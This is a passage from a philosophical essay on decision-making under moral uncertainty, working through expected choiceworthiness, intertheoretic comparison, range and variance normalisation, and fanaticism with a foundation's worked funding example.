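Here *d*(*a* | *Tᵢ*) is how much the person would desire option *a*, all things considered, supposing theory *i* were true. That desire can reflect morality, self-interest and anything else she cares about.

Makins describes a lottery winner choosing between giving to a malaria charity and giving to his family. On an impartial theory, in which he has 0.4 credence, the charity scores 1,000 and the family 10. On a family-centred theory, in which he has 0.6 credence, the charity scores 40 and the family 60. MEC favours the charity by 424 to 40. But suppose the winner's desire to give to the charity would be only 30 (an invented figure) even if he were sure the impartial theory was true. If his other desires match the theories' scores, the charity's total falls to 36, below the family's 40, so he gives the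 money to his family.

In the worked example, the ranking stays the same if the desires of the foundation's board match the table. But suppose the board would care three times as much about the human-centred theory's scores, if that theory were true, as about the other theories' scores. Reflection then gets 2.5 + 4.8 + 0.3 = 7.6 and the human-centred campaign gets −3.0 + 12.0 − 0.2 = 8.8, so the campaign wins, even though the foundation's credences and forecasts haven't changed. Two boards that differ only in how much they would care can therefore rank the projects differently, and on Makins's account neither is irrational.

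The reform makes it easier to include theories that don't assign numbers to options. The board could suppose that deception is absolutely forbidden and ask how much it would then want to avoid a misleading campaign. The reform also keeps a theory from dominating the decision just because its figures are huge, since the board needn't care in proportion to them.

Makins argues that the reform also avoids the problem of comparing theories, because all the scores now measure the same thing, the strength of a person's desires. The philosopher Richard Bradley has doubted whether desires under different suppositions can be compared. Makins replies that people easily compare beliefs under different suppositions. For example, they can ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive skin test.

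Even if Makins is right about that, his method may not solve a conscientious funder's problem. She wants her desires to match what matters morally, so she still has to decide how strongly to care if each theory is true, which is close to the original question of how to compare them. A less conscientious funder can discount a demanding theory by not caring much about it. Makins accepts this. His account covers only whether people's choices serve their desires, and others can still criticise those desires on moral grounds.

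## How the theories are put on one scale

The highest score in every column of the foundation's table is 10, and MEC treated those 10s as equal in size. The theories don't determine whether the 10s are equal, because each theory fixes only the ratios of the gaps between its own scores.

Multiplying a whole column by a constant therefore leaves its theory unchanged but can change the combined ranking. If the foundation multiplies all its total-welfare scores by *k*, the two leading options have these expected scores:

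- reflection: 2.5*k* + 1.9
- total-welfare campaign: 5*k* − 2.6

They tie at 6.4 when *k* is 1.8, and the campaign comes first when *k* is higher. The human-centred campaign would overtake reflection if its theory's scores counted more than 2.5 times as heavily, and the suffering-focused campaign would if its theory's counted more than 11 times as heavily.

Under MEC, multiplying a theory's scores changes the ranking in the same way as changing its credence. Counting the total-welfare scores 1.8 times as heavily has the same effect as raising the theory's credence from 0.5 to about 0.64, which is where the total-welfare campaign overtook reflection in the earlier calculation of what moral research is worth. So a foundation that refines its credences for years and then picks its units carelessly has wasted much of the effort. Anyone using MEC has to find a common unit, whereas the moral parliament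 and Nash bargaining don't need one.

### Looking for something both theories value

An obvious way to find a common unit is to look for cases where the theories agree. Andrew Sepielli once proposed finding options for which two theories agree on the ratios between differences in value, then treating those differences as the same size in both theories. For example, utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one.

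MacAskill and colleagues show that Sepielli's proposal can produce contradictory exchange rates. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. If both women are 16, treating the second woman adds √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism and 9 on utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit is worth nine utilitarian ones. If both are 64, treating the second woman adds √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism and still 9 on utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit is worth about 16.5 utilitarian ones, which MacAskill and colleagues round to 18. Sepielli later gave up the proposal.

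Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, looks for agreement in what the theories value and why. His main example is Clara, who is certain that pleasure is good but unsure whether beauty is good in itself. She has credence *p* in a theory that values only pleasure and 1 − *p* in one that values both. Tarsney calls a unit of pleasure a hedon, and the amount of beauty worth one hedon on the second theory an aestheton. Because Clara has no doubts about how much pleasure matters, a hedon can serve as the common unit:

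expected value = hedons + (1 − *p*) × aesthetons

If *p* is 0.6, an option with 6 hedons and 12 aesthetons is worth 10.8, so she should prefer it to an option with 10 hedons and no aesthetons.

This method can also link theories that have nothing in common. For example, Clara can compare a theory that values only pleasure with one that values only knowledge if she has some credence in a third theory that values both, and she has no conflicting exchange rate from elsewhere.

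The method also applies to theories that absolutely forbid some acts, not just to theories about good outcomes. David is certain that some acts are absolutely forbidden, and that he must avoid any act that is more likely than not to be one of them. He could kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten innocent people, but Thomas may himself be an innocent threat, and David is unsure whether killing innocent threats is forbidden. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.7 chance that Thomas is innocent and, independently, a 0.6 chance that killing an innocent threat is forbidden. The chance that killing Thomas is forbidden is then 0.42, so David may kill him. All the theories David takes seriously share the same threshold, so he can apply it to his factual and moral doubts together.

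The foundation's total-welfare and human-centred theories both value human lives, so it might be able to use that shared value to put them on one scale. Suppose its forecasters had scored a benchmark project, which prevents a thousand human deaths, at 0.02 on the total-welfare theory and 0.04 on the human-centred one. If those deaths matter equally on both theories, the foundation has to double its total-welfare scores. The total-welfare campaign then scores 7.4, ahead of reflection at 6.9.

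But the theories may not agree about that. Tarsney describes a similar difficulty for Simone, who divides her credence between utilitarianism and a theory that gives people below some threshold of wellbeing twice the weight of people above it. The second theory could be giving extra weight to the badly off or less weight to everyone else, and Tarsney thinks this depends on the reasons behind the theory. The badly off get extra weight if deprivation is bad in itself, beyond the suffering it causes, while the better off get less if people with enough can't demand as much concern from others.

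If the theory provides no reasons, Simone can still set limits on the exchange rate. The theory's weight for the badly off should be between one and two times the utilitarian weight. Suppose she divides her credence evenly and can give either 10 units of wellbeing to people below the threshold or a larger amount to people above it. For any weight within those limits, she should help the badly off if the larger amount is under 13.3 units, and the better off if it is over 15. The choice depends on the unsettled exchange rate only when the larger amount is between those figures.

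Tarsney concedes that groups of theories with enough in common to be compared, which he calls comparability classes, may be "few, small, and far between". Even two theories that both value pleasure may not value it equally. Suppose Clara is unsure whether only pleasure has value or other things do too. She might find the first theory plausible mainly if moral facts are independent of people's attitudes, and the second mainly if they aren't. She would then have no clear reason to treat a unit of pleasure as equally valuable on both theories.

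He also speculates that a person could hedge within a class of theories and make a best guess between classes. The foundation's result would then depend on how it groups the theories. If the total-welfare and human-centred theories belong together, their class has 0.9 of the credence, and within it reflection wins by 4.1 to 2.6. If the total-welfare theory instead belongs with the suffering-focused one, because both count suffering as bad whoever suffers, their class has 0.6. The total-welfare campaign then wins by 4.8 to 2.8, and the foundation ignores the human-centred theory. A best guess between classes thus repeats a weakness of My Favourite Theory at the level of classes.

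### How much everything matters

Rough comparisons seem possible even between theories with little in common. Tarsney imagines someone, equally divided between utilitarianism and Kantianism, who could push an innocent person in front of a trolley to save another person's life and prevent $1,000 of damage to a car. For a utilitarian, killing one person to save another is roughly neutral, so preventing the damage is a reason to push. But it seems clear that the possible wrong of killing outweighs the possible benefit of saving the car. If that judgement is correct, there must be some basis for comparing the two theories.

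MacAskill and colleagues reject the assumption behind the problem, that a moral theory consists only of its ranking of options, including lotteries. They propose a universal scale of choiceworthiness, on which a theory's scores have an absolute size. Two theories could then have all the same rankings and ratios but differ in how much everything matters. Jacob Ross had suggested that such theories would differ in how disappointed people should be when things go badly.

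Two people could agree about which outcomes are better and by what proportions, while one of them feels everything five times as strongly. If each outcome warrants a particular absolute strength of feeling, as that suggestion holds, at least one of them is making a moral mistake. It seems more natural to think they just have different temperaments.

Even if a universal scale exists, the foundation still has to decide where its theories lie on it. Suppose that, if the total-welfare theory is true, the foundation is 90 percent confident that the theory's scores are the right size and gives a 10 percent chance to a version on which everything matters ten times as much. The average multiplier is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, so the total-welfare campaign ranks first. The less likely version contributes 1 of that 1.9, which is more than half of the theory's influence.

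Without a universal scale, averaging over possible exchange rates can give contradictory answers. Suppose the foundation thinks a total-welfare unit is equally likely to be worth four units of the other theories or a quarter of one. If it converts all scores into the other theories' units, it multiplies the total-welfare scores by 2.125 on average, and the total-welfare campaign wins. If it converts all scores into total-welfare units, it multiplies the other two theories' scores by 2.125 on average, and reflection wins. A universal scale would provide a unit independent of the theories. The foundation would then need probabilities for each theory's position on that scale, and it is hard to see what evidence could support them.

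Constructivists about these comparisons hold that the correct comparison is the one a person would reach by following good general norms for forming beliefs, such as preferring simple views and not changing her mind without a reason. She does not have to discover a scale that exists independently of her deliberation. For example, someone who has always valued only pleasure may come to suspect that beauty matters too. Any comparison that changed the value of pleasure would imply that she had been misjudging it, and she has no evidence of that. She should therefore keep its value the same on both theories. Tarsney treats Clara's case the same way.

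This account explains where a comparison comes from without requiring facts about how valuable pleasure would be if a false theory were true. The norms give less guidance in harder cases. A funder who begins to suspect that suffering matters ten times as much as an equal amount of happiness must decide whether she has been underrating suffering or overrating happiness. Her answer can change the exchange rate between the theories by a factor of ten, and a preference for simple or familiar beliefs doesn't clearly favour either answer.

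### Giving every theory an equal say

If the theories' content doesn't provide a common unit, a funder can construct one from the pattern of their scores. Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation, which treats the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad, so that each theory's scores have the same range. In the foundation's table the ranges are 16, 16 and 12. Dividing each column by its range and weighting by credence gives reflection 0.28, the total-welfare campaign 0.15, the human-centred campaign 0.05, doing nothing 0 and the suffering-focused campaign −0.14. The ranking stays the same.

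Lockhart compared his rule to an election in which every vote counts equally, however strongly the voters feel. Sepielli objected that equalising the gap between the best and worst options is arbitrary, since one could instead equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint about a rule for comparing people's preferences.

MacAskill and colleagues agree that nobody can be unfair to a theory, and that the scores should reflect any difference in how much is at stake on each theory. But they think giving two theories an equal say is reasonable when there is no fact about how they compare, because a funder still needs to avoid favouring one of them by her choice of unit.

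They illustrate the danger with total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which divides that sum by the number of people. If a funder assumes the theories agree on how much a benefit to one person matters in a world with one inhabitant, then in a world of eight billion people that benefit matters eight billion times as much under the total theory as under the average theory, which divides it by the population. If she assumes they agree in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average theory dominates nearly every real decision.

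MacAskill and colleagues argue that range normalisation also favours some theories. In their example, Sophie has 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is as wrong as anything can be. Her other 99 percent is in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony to saving 10 billion lives. If the two ranges are made equal, a single lie on the first theory is as bad as the gap between those extremes on the second. Sophie therefore must not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. The absolutist theory has this much influence because it sorts acts into just two groups, very far apart, while most acts on the utilitarian theory fall close together.

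Variance normalisation takes all of a theory's scores into account. A theory's variance is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance. To give every theory the same variance, the funder divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation.

Suppose there are 100 possible acts. One theory scores half of them 0 and half 1. Another scores 98 of them 0, one 0.5 and one −0.5. Both theories have a range of 1, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07. Dividing each theory's scores by its standard deviation gives the first a range of 2 and the second a range of about 14, so an ordinary wrong on the first theory no longer counts as much as the worst catastrophe on the second.

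MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments that variance normalisation is the right way to give theories equal influence, both relying on proofs by Owen Cotton-Barratt. The first starts from a theory that scores all options the same, which can't influence any decision. With two options, each theory's pair of scores is a point on a graph, and the theories with no influence lie on a diagonal line. The further a theory is from that line, the more it can affect the choice. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so making the distances equal also makes the variances equal. The same reasoning works for any finite number of equally weighted options.

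MacAskill and colleagues find their other argument, which borrows the idea of voting power, more compelling. If we add a tiny amount of credence to one theory before knowing how credence will be divided among the theories, the resulting decisions should improve by that theory's own standard. They propose that theories have an equal say if the expected improvement is the same whichever theory receives the extra credence. Only variance normalisation meets this condition when the same common scale is used to make the decisions and to measure the improvement.

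These proofs show what follows from two definitions of an equal say, but not that theories ought to have one, and Clara's case suggests that sometimes they shouldn't. If pleasure and beauty vary independently and by equal amounts across her options, scores on the theory that values both are √2 times as spread out as scores on the pleasure-only theory. Equalising the variances would make a unit of pleasure count only about 71 percent as much on the theory that values both, although Clara is certain how much pleasure matters. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this result by using variance normalisation only for theories that can't be compared in any other way.

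In the worked example, the standard deviations of the three columns are 5.87, 5.74 and 4.49. Dividing by them gives:

| Option | Total-welfare (0.5) | Human-centred (0.4) | Suffering-focused (0.1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support open moral reflection | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Spread total-welfare values | 1.70 | −1.05 | −0.45 | 0.39 |
| Spread human-centred values | −1.02 | 1.74 | −0.45 | 0.14 |
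| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread suffering-focused values | −0.68 | −0.70 | 2.23 | −0.40 |

The order is the same as under MEC with the original figures, because the columns already had similar spreads. If the foundation had first multiplied its total-welfare scores by 1.8, or by 1,000, their standard deviation would have grown by the same factor and the table would be the same.

### An option that nobody would choose

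Suppose someone now submits a sixth proposal, which scores −100 on the total-welfare theory and 0 on the other two. The foundation would never fund it, because reflection is better on every theory. But if the foundation includes it when calculating the variances, the ranking changes:

| Option | Five options | Six options |
|---|---|---|
| Spread human-centred values | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Support open moral reflection | 0.77 | 0.44 |
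| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Spread suffering-focused values | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| Spread total-welfare values | 0.39 | −0.37 |
| Sixth proposal | – | −1.32 |

The sixth proposal raises the standard deviation of the total-welfare scores from 5.9 to 38.0, so the normalised gaps between the original options on that theory shrink to less than a sixth of their former size. The human-centred theory now has far more influence over the choice between those options, despite its lower credence. A score of about −40 for the sixth proposal would have been enough to put the human-centred campaign ahead of reflection. Range normalisation produces the same reversal, with scores of 0.21 for the human-centred campaign and 0.15 for reflection. Anyone who can add hopeless proposals to the list can therefore weaken a theory they dislike.

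Changing the exchange rate from one choice to the next can also lead a funder to make a series of decisions that together are worse on every theory, including those that Gustafsson describes. The parliament's three grants, each worth +1 on two theories and −3 on the third, are a simple example. If the only options are to accept or reject a grant, range normalisation treats the gain of 1 and the loss of 3 as equal, so it approves all three, as the parliament did.

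The usual reply is to calculate the variance over a wide, fixed set of possible options instead of this year's list. A theory on which little is at stake this year then has little influence this year, and the exchange rate stays the same between decisions. Suppose the foundation used a library of a thousand projects whose scores had the same means and standard deviations as the original five. Even if it added the sixth proposal to the library, the standard deviation on the total-welfare theory would rise only from 5.9 to 6.7, and reflection would still score higher than the human-centred campaign, at about 0.72 to 0.20.

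The foundation then has to decide what belongs in the library. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that the variance isn't defined without a measure over possible options, meaning a rule for how much each one counts. If every entry counts equally, dividing one project into fifty slightly different versions gives it fifty times the weight. A measure can prevent this by splitting the project's original weight among the versions, but that doesn't settle how much weight disasters should get compared with ordinary grants. Filling the library with options that are disasters on the total-welfare theory would have the same effect as the sixth proposal.

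### Three views about the best and worst futures

In the worked example, sensible ways of setting the scale mostly agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, give an example in which they don't. They divide credence equally among three utilitarian views, which differ about whether value has limits. On the first it has none. On the second it has both an upper and a lower limit. On the third it has an upper limit but no lower one, so a bad enough future can outweigh any good one. The earlier scores for a common-sense utopia confined to the solar system came from these views, and the full table adds the worst feasible future:

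| Outcome | No limits | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If the three views agree about the gap between extinction and the best feasible future, the average score of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.53. A guaranteed common-sense utopia is then exactly as good as a 53 percent chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. (The essay prints 54 percent.)

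Moorhouse and MacAskill then compare a safety-focused option with an upside-focused one:

| Option | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

They use "eutopia" for a future at least nearly as good as the best feasible one. For a simple calculation, take eutopia to be the best feasible future and dystopia to be the worst. On the view without limits, the safety-focused option scores 0.05 and the upside-focused one 0.6. With both limits, they score 0.77 and 0.6. With only an upper limit, they score 0.77 and −999.3. These are the averages under different ways of comparing the views:

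| Gap treated as equal on all three views | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −332.7 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| None: views compared in pairs | 167 | 1,667 |

(Each row has its own unit, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

The choice of scale can change which option is favoured, even when the credences, forecasts and moral views stay the same. Setting the gap between extinction and the best future to the same size for every view strongly favours safety, because the third view then contributes a possible loss of 10,000. Setting the gap between the worst future and extinction to the same size instead divides the third view's scores by 10,000, so that view has almost no influence and the upside-focused option wins.

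The pairwise method is closer to Tarsney's, since it is based on what the views have in common. The view without limits and the view with only an upper limit treat additional bad things the same way, so Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that they agree about how bad those things are. The worst future should then score −10,000 on both, so all the scores on the view without limits are multiplied by 10,000. The two views with an upper limit plausibly agree about the distance from zero to that limit, so their scores stay as they are. On this common scale, the best future is worth 10,000 on the view without limits and 1 on each of the others. The view without limits therefore dominates, and the upside-focused option scores about ten times as much as the safety-focused one.

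The argument for the first step is reasonable but not conclusive. A view with an upper limit might give less weight to good things than a view without one, as the pairwise method assumes, or it might give more weight to bad things. Simone faced the same question about the badly off and the better off. If the two views instead agreed about good things on a small scale, the exchange rate could be very different.

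For variance normalisation, Moorhouse and MacAskill fix a probability distribution over outcomes and scale the theories so that each has the same standard deviation under it. They find the two options nearly tied, with safety slightly ahead. A small change in that distribution can reverse the ranking, even if the options' own risks stay the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that the distribution gives a 10 percent chance to the best future, 60 percent to common-sense utopia, 1 percent to the worst future and the rest to extinction. The upside-focused option then wins by 0.78 to 0.68. If the chance of the worst future is 0.1 percent instead, with extinction making up the difference, safety wins by 0.72 to 0.13. Making the worst future less likely lowers the standard deviation on the view with only an upper limit, so that view's large negative scores count for more after normalisation.

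Moorhouse and MacAskill reject all three methods that fix a gap between two outcomes, because the results depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a view that sets no upper limit on value, the best feasible future became correspondingly better. Suppose a project had been worth a millionth of the gap between extinction and the best future on that view. After the discovery, it would be worth less than a million-billionth of the gap, while its score on a view with limits might barely change. A funder using this gap to compare the views would therefore give the view without limits less than a billionth of its former weight in assessing the project. It seems absurd that discovering more room for good things should make the view on which that room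 matters most almost irrelevant.

Variance normalisation avoids this objection only if the distribution is fixed. If the funder revised it after learning that the universe was larger, very good and very bad futures would be further apart in value on the view without limits, and that view would lose weight again. So she needs a distribution that doesn't change with her evidence about what is possible, and it is unclear where she should get one.

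Moorhouse and MacAskill say they "don't want to push any strong conclusions" from these comparisons, but they make two limited claims. First, different plausible methods can favour different options, and some methods are sensitive to both very good and very bad futures while others respond mainly to very bad ones. Second, the gap between extinction and the best future should probably count for more on the view without limits than on the other two, because both variance normalisation and pairwise comparison have this result. That view would then usually determine the choice between options that are all better than extinction. A funder could use this second claim to compare two campaigns that would each lead to a decent future, but not to decide how much risk of a terrible future to accept for a better chance of the best one.

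## Whether an improbable theory with enormous stakes should decide

The choice of scale matters most when one theory's scores are far larger than the others'. Suppose the foundation multiplies its suffering-focused scores by *k* and has credence *q* in that theory. The other two theories share the remaining credence in their present ratio of five to four. Averaged over those two, reflection scores (5 × 5 + 4 × 4) / 9, or 41/9, and the suffering-focused campaign scores −4. Under MEC, the expected scores are:

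- reflection: (1 − *q*) × 41/9 + 3*qk*
- suffering-focused campaign: (1 − *q*) × (−4) + 10*qk*

The campaign comes first when 7*qk* is greater than (1 − *q*) × 77/9, which means:

*k* > 11/9 × (1 − *q*)/*q*

| Credence in the suffering-focused theory | Multiplier above which its campaign wins |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 1% | 121 |
| 0.1% | about 1,220 |

At 0.1 percent credence and a multiplier of 2,000, MEC requires the foundation to fund a campaign that it is 99.9 percent sure would do harm. For any credence above zero, a large enough finite multiplier gives the same result.

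This is a clear case of fanaticism, which *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines formally. A method is fanatical at, say, the 5 percent level if, for any starting set of theories and options, someone could add new theories with a combined credence of at most 5 percent and make the overall ranking match the new theories' ranking instead of the one the original theories would have produced. A method that is fanatical at every level, however low, is "Pascalian", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth any finite sacrifice.

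They prove that MEC is Pascalian, because the gaps between options on the new theory can always be made large enough to outweigh the other theories. The definition excludes some cases in which an improbable theory settles a choice. If two theories with almost all the credence favour opposite options equally strongly, a third with 1 percent can reasonably break the tie.

### How lasting changes enlarge the stakes

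Changes in values can easily produce multipliers larger than 1,220. Suppose a new value has the same effect every year for a million years. A theory that discounts value at 1 percent a year counts those years as about 100, while a theory without a discount counts them in full, so the stakes are 10,000 times as large without the discount. With a multiplier of 10,000, the suffering-focused campaign would win at any credence above about 0.012 percent, or one in 8,200.

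The change doesn't have to be certain to last. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting a million years and otherwise lasts a hundred, its expected duration is about 1,100 years. That is 11 times as long as a hundred years, so even this small chance brings the multiplier to the threshold for a theory with 10 percent credence. A funder may therefore end up acting on the product of a small probability about the facts and a small credence in a theory.

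Long-lasting effects can also leave a theory with substantial credence almost no influence on the ranking. Suppose the figures in the foundation's table covered only a hundred years, the same yearly effects continued for a million years, and only the human-centred theory discounted them. Multiplying the other two theories' columns by 10,000 gives the total-welfare campaign about 48,000 units and reflection about 28,000. The human-centred theory contributes less than 3 units to either total, despite its 40 percent credence.

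### Large populations

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show a similar effect with theories about the value of populations. The Total View ranks outcomes by total wellbeing and the Average View by average wellbeing. Suppose a world's average wellbeing is 50 and we could add one person with a wellbeing of 10. The total rises by 10 whatever the world's population. The average falls by about 3.6 if the world has ten people, but by only five billionths if it has eight billion. Adding the person therefore has positive expected value once the population is large enough, at any fixed exchange rate between the two views and any credence in the Total View above zero.

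They find the same pattern in choices about reducing the risk of human extinction or settling other planets. As the possible future population grows, the Total View's stakes grow without limit, while the opposing stakes on the rival views they consider stay bounded. Those rivals include views on which each extra person adds less value than the last, and "person-affecting" views on which only people who already exist, or who will exist whatever we do, count morally.

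The proof requires that the theories give numerical values to outcomes and rank all of them consistently, that an outcome's value doesn't depend on whether it is the one that actually occurs, and that the exchange rate between theories doesn't change with the size of the population. Greaves and Ord also compare only how good outcomes are, leaving aside rights and duties.

To see whether real populations are large enough, they consider a sacrifice of 0.1 percent of the present generation's lifetime wellbeing that reduces the probability of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. They suppose that humanity would otherwise last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. That is 10,000 future generations, so the reduction in risk is worth a tenth of one generation's wellbeing. On the Total View, the net gain is 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099, which is 99 times the loss of 0.001 on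 a person-affecting view. The sacrifice therefore has positive expected value if a person's credence in the Total View is more than about 1 percent of her credence in the person-affecting view.

This result depends on the estimate of risk. If the sacrifice reduced the probability of extinction by only one in ten million, the gain would equal the loss even on the Total View, and no credence in that view would justify the sacrifice.

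For settling 100,000 planets, their estimates give a ratio of 100 million to one. A ratio that large can favor trying to change a society's values even when success is very unlikely. Suppose a campaign to make people value space settlement cost the present generation as much as the settlement and had only a one-in-a-million chance of bringing it about. The ratio would still be about 99.

The dominant view can be a Critical Level view rather than the Total View. On Critical Level views, adding a person improves the world only if her wellbeing is above some threshold. If someone has 40 percent credence in the Total View and 10 percent in a view with a threshold of α, her expected values are the same as if she had 50 percent credence in a view with a threshold of α/5. If she has enough credence in high thresholds, or expects future lives to be mediocre, a larger population might be worse on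 the dominant view.

Greaves and Ord's estimates also assume that the Total View and the person-affecting view assign the same value to a benefit to someone who already exists. They say domination is considerably harder to produce on a common scale built from the pattern of the theories' scores, and leave open whether it would happen in practice on such a scale.

They have doubts about the expected-value approach. A minuscule credence that it is good to set cats on fire for fun shouldn't determine how anyone acts, however good doing so would be if that view were right. They compare this to Nick Bostrom's case of Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed man claims to have secret powers and promises an astronomical reward to anyone who hands over a wallet. But it is sensible to insure a house against a fire with well under a 1 percent chance of happening. They think extinction and settlement are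 more like the insurance case, because an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1 percent credence in the Total View or its relatives, and the implications of those views in these cases aren't repugnant.

Greaves and Ord are less comfortable with another result. The expected-value approach ranks any flourishing population below some much larger one in which every life is barely above the averaged threshold. This follows from any credence above zero in Critical Level views, including the Total View, so it looks more like the mugging. They think it supports only a limited change to the expected-value approach for extreme cases, but they don't consider it unreasonable to reject the approach altogether.

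### Ways to limit a theory's influence

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 percent sure of utilitarianism and has 1 percent credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If we represent "absolutely wrong" as minus infinity, the lie's expected choiceworthiness is also minus infinity. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which it is absolutely wrong to let the ten die. Both options might then be infinitely wrong, and if he also has some credence in theories on which each is infinitely right, neither has a defined expected value. They concede that this "simply breaks MEC" (maximizing expected choiceworthiness).

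Their main reply is that infinite and enormous values cause the same trouble under uncertainty about facts, so a solution there will probably also work for moral uncertainty. They also suggest that absolutist theories might only rank options, in which case a funder could include them through the Borda Rule. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) examines whether solutions from decision theory do carry over to moral uncertainty.

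One solution is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be, so that none has astronomical stakes. Baker replies that a person with real moral doubt can't impose such limits on every theory, since some plausible theories have none. On a total-welfare theory, for example, another happy life adds the same value however many already exist. A version with an upper limit is a different theory, which she can add to her list, but any credence she leaves in the unlimited version can still dominate.

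She could instead leave the theories as they are and be cautious about risk. Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion gives less weight to improbable gains. But larger stakes can make up for a low weight unless it is zero, and if it is zero, she ignores small risks of disaster.

Caution can also take the orthodox form described earlier, which converts choiceworthiness into a utility that rises more slowly. In Baker's example, this utility stays between −100 and 100. Suppose two options score 10 and 5 on a moderate theory with 99.999 percent credence, and 5 and 1,000,000 on a fanatical theory with the remaining 0.001 percent. Their expected choiceworthiness is about 10 and 15, so MEC ranks the second option higher. After conversion, their expected utilities are about 9.97 and 5, so the first option ranks higher.

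The same function would protect the foundation if its suffering-focused scores were a million times larger. Reflection's 3 million and the campaign's 10 million would both become 100, so the theory would have no effect on the choice between them, even though their scores differ by 7 million. Baker gives a case in which ignoring such a difference is clearly a mistake. One theory, with 49 percent credence, favours an option by 100,000, and another, with 51 percent, favours the alternative by 10,000. Both gaps become 100, so the cautious rule chooses the alternative, although the first theory has ten times the stakes and almost the same credence.

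Baker's other objection to caution is that a person may be unsure whether caution about morality is right. In the example with the fanatical theory, MEC favours the second option by 5 and the cautious rule favours the first by 4.97. If the fanatical theory's large score were ten times larger, MEC's margin would grow to 95 and the cautious rule's would stay at 4.97. Someone who weighed the two rules by expected value would then follow MEC even if her credence in it were only about 5 percent. There is no agreed method for weighing rules against each other, but a defender of caution has to explain why the larger margin should be ignored.

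A third solution is to ignore possibilities that we know to be false, even if we give them some tiny probability. This works well against the mugger, since we plausibly know that he has no secret powers. Baker doubts that we know high-stakes moral theories to be false in the same way. Absolutist theories have had serious defenders, and so has longtermism, the view that present choices matter enormously because of their effects on the distant future.

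The hardest theories to rule out are what Baker calls fanatical amplifications, versions of familiar theories on which everything matters, say, a million times more. Philosophers usually compare theories by their verdicts and explanations, but an amplification does as well as the original on both, so only raw intuition about how much things matter is left for choosing between them.

Greaves and Ord think it is reasonable to have very low credence in such "hysterical" theories. How low it has to be depends on how fast it falls as the stakes rise. If each tenfold amplification is a hundred times less credible than the last, each adds a tenth as much to the expected stakes, and the total stays finite. If each is only ten times less credible, they all add the same amount, and the total grows without limit. It isn't obvious what evidence a funder could use to determine which pattern is right.

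The last solution Baker considers is to normalise the theories so that each has an equal say at equal credence. Baker imagines someone divided equally between Peter Singer's demanding view of charity and Dudeism, a comic religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. Normalisation gives bowling and drinking cocktails as much weight in that person's decisions as helping people in desperate need. The example is a good reason not to normalise every pair of theories. It has less force against MacAskill and colleagues, who normalise only theories that can't be compared in any other way. But when normalisation is limited to those theories, it can't prevent fanaticism among theories that can be compared.

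Baker concludes that fanaticism makes MEC significantly less plausible than its rivals, though it doesn't prove MEC false. A defender of MEC could reply that people should follow the true theory of rational choice even when they are unsure which one it is, and that the true theory is cautious. Harman holds a similar view about morality, and the defender would have to accept that view about decision theory but reject it about ethics.

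### Ignoring extreme scores

Szabo and colleagues keep the common scale but replace the average. Their example is a firefighting robot that has 99 percent credence in a utilitarian theory and 1 percent in a theory of strict duties. The first room scores −1 under the utilitarian theory and −10,000 under the duty theory. The second scores −2 and −1,000. The expected scores are about −101 and −12, so under MEC the robot enters the second room, even though the first is better under the utilitarian theory.

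One of their alternatives removes the theories that give each option its highest and lowest scores, up to a chosen amount of credence at each end, and then adds up the rest. If the robot trims up to 10 percent, the duty theory drops out and the robot enters the first room. They prove that this trimmed mean isn't fanatical about theories with credence at or below the chosen level, but is fanatical about theories just above it. If the foundation trimmed 10 percent, a suffering-focused theory with 10 percent credence could never dominate the ranking, however high its stakes, but one with 11 percent could.

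The trimmed mean also has a flaw, at least as they define it, because it doesn't rescale the remaining credences to add up to 1. Take three theories with credences of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Option A scores 10, 11 and 9 on them, and option B scores 9.5, 8 and 8.5. Trimming 10 percent removes the second and third theories from A's score, leaving 0.8 × 10 = 8. It removes only the second theory from B's score, leaving 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 8.5 = 8.45. B therefore ranks higher, although A is better on every theory. Rescaling the credences corrects this case, giving A 10 and B about 9.4.

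Their other alternative is to choose the option with the highest median score. An option's median is the score for which at most half the credence is in theories that score the option lower, and at most half is in theories that score it higher. If two scores qualify, the median is their average. Szabo and colleagues prove that this method isn't fanatical at any level below one half.

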